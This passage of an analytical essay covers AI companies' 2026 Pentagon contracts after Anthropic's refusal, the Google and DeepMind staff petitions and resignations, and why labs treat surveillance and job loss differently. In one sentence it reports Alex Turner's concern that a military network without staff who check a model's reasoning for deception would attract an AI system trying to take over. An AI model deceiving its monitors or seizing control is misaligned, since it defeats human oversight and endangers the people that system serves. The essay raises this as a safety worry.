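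Google signed in April. xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for AI on its classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

OpenAI's and Google's American employees are about as exposed to domestic surveillance as Anthropic's, so personal exposure can't explain why their companies chose differently. The founders' beliefs may explain more. Commercial circumstances may have mattered too, since Google did a lot of business with the government and was also fighting its antitrust cases. But Anthropic also had a lot to lose, and it had fewer other products to rely on.

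Google pledged in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed those commitments in February 2025. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, writes that the new contract has only non-binding language that the military "should not" use the model in certain ways. He reports that Demis Hassabis defended military work as necessary for democratic values to prevail. Google had not abandoned every limit, though. Turner credits it with withdrawing from the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

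### Staff protests

Turner's campaign began with harm to people he didn't know. In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two US citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis during a crackdown on immigration. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and set out to end the contracts. More than 900 Google employees signed a petition with the same aim, according to Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026).

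Some of these employees may have felt less safe themselves. Futurism's *Anybody Home?* reports that a federal agent came unannounced to Google's Massachusetts office the previous fall and tried to get in, and that after Pretti's death staff asked what the company was doing to protect them. A Google engineer on a work visa had a personal reason to oppose the contracts. Turner says a picture of Pretti that regularly appeared on his phone kept him going when he was frightened.

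When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner shifted his attention to Google's own negotiations. He gathered about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff on a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. They asked only for protections for Americans, to match Anthropic's. Turner now regrets making what he calls "too small of an ask", and he later drafted a contract with more protections for non-Americans. Staff can evidently notice that a limit leaves out foreigners and try to correct it.

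He hoped Dean would threaten to resign, because he doubted Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers left but thought it might give in to keep one person it couldn't replace. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still signed its contract. Dean left by early August, though no public evidence shows that the contract was why. Hassabis had passed Turner's 25-page proposal to policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it, and Turner resigned.

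More than 600 Google employees had also asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) describes their letter, in which they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Quartz (2026) reports that the signatories thought only a complete refusal could rule out harmful uses, which might otherwise happen without their knowledge. In 2018 a staff petition had helped persuade Google not to renew its Project Maven contract. The 2026 letter failed, even though developers were no less exposed to surveillance than before. Google now had more to gain from AI contracts, and it had seen from Anthropic's punishment what might happen if it refused.

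Workers at DeepMind's British offices began trying to unionize over military contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. In October, Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer in London, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on sending power through the grid more efficiently, and came to believe that the company would help kill people. The Israeli military is very unlikely to attack an engineer in London. As a foreigner, she also lacked the protection from American surveillance that Anthropic had demanded for Americans, but she objected mainly to war.

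Her resignation and Turner's count against the idea that developers care only about harms that could affect them. The resignations don't show what most staff think, since Google has well over 100,000 employees and very few resigned. Turner also gave a reason that fits the severity view. He argued that a military network without staff trained to check a model's written reasoning for deception would be an attractive target for an AI system trying to take over. But he put that argument in an appendix, and says that anger over Pretti's death drove him to act.

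### Why Anthropic treated the two harms differently

Anthropic turned down a customer to limit surveillance, while it has responded to job loss with research, warnings, donations and policy proposals. Developers' personal exposure could explain the difference, because $10 million in shares protects an engineer from the effects of a layoff but not from a government that can search her messages. The severity of the harms could also explain it, since a government can compensate a laid-off clerk, but a regime that watches everyone might last forever.

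Commercial incentives explain the difference at least as well. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and even the billions it later stood to lose were only part of its business. Saving labor, by contrast, is one of the main reasons companies buy AI. A lab that refused to serve any employer planning layoffs would turn away a large share of its customers, and its founders might not do so even if they worried a great deal about the clerks.
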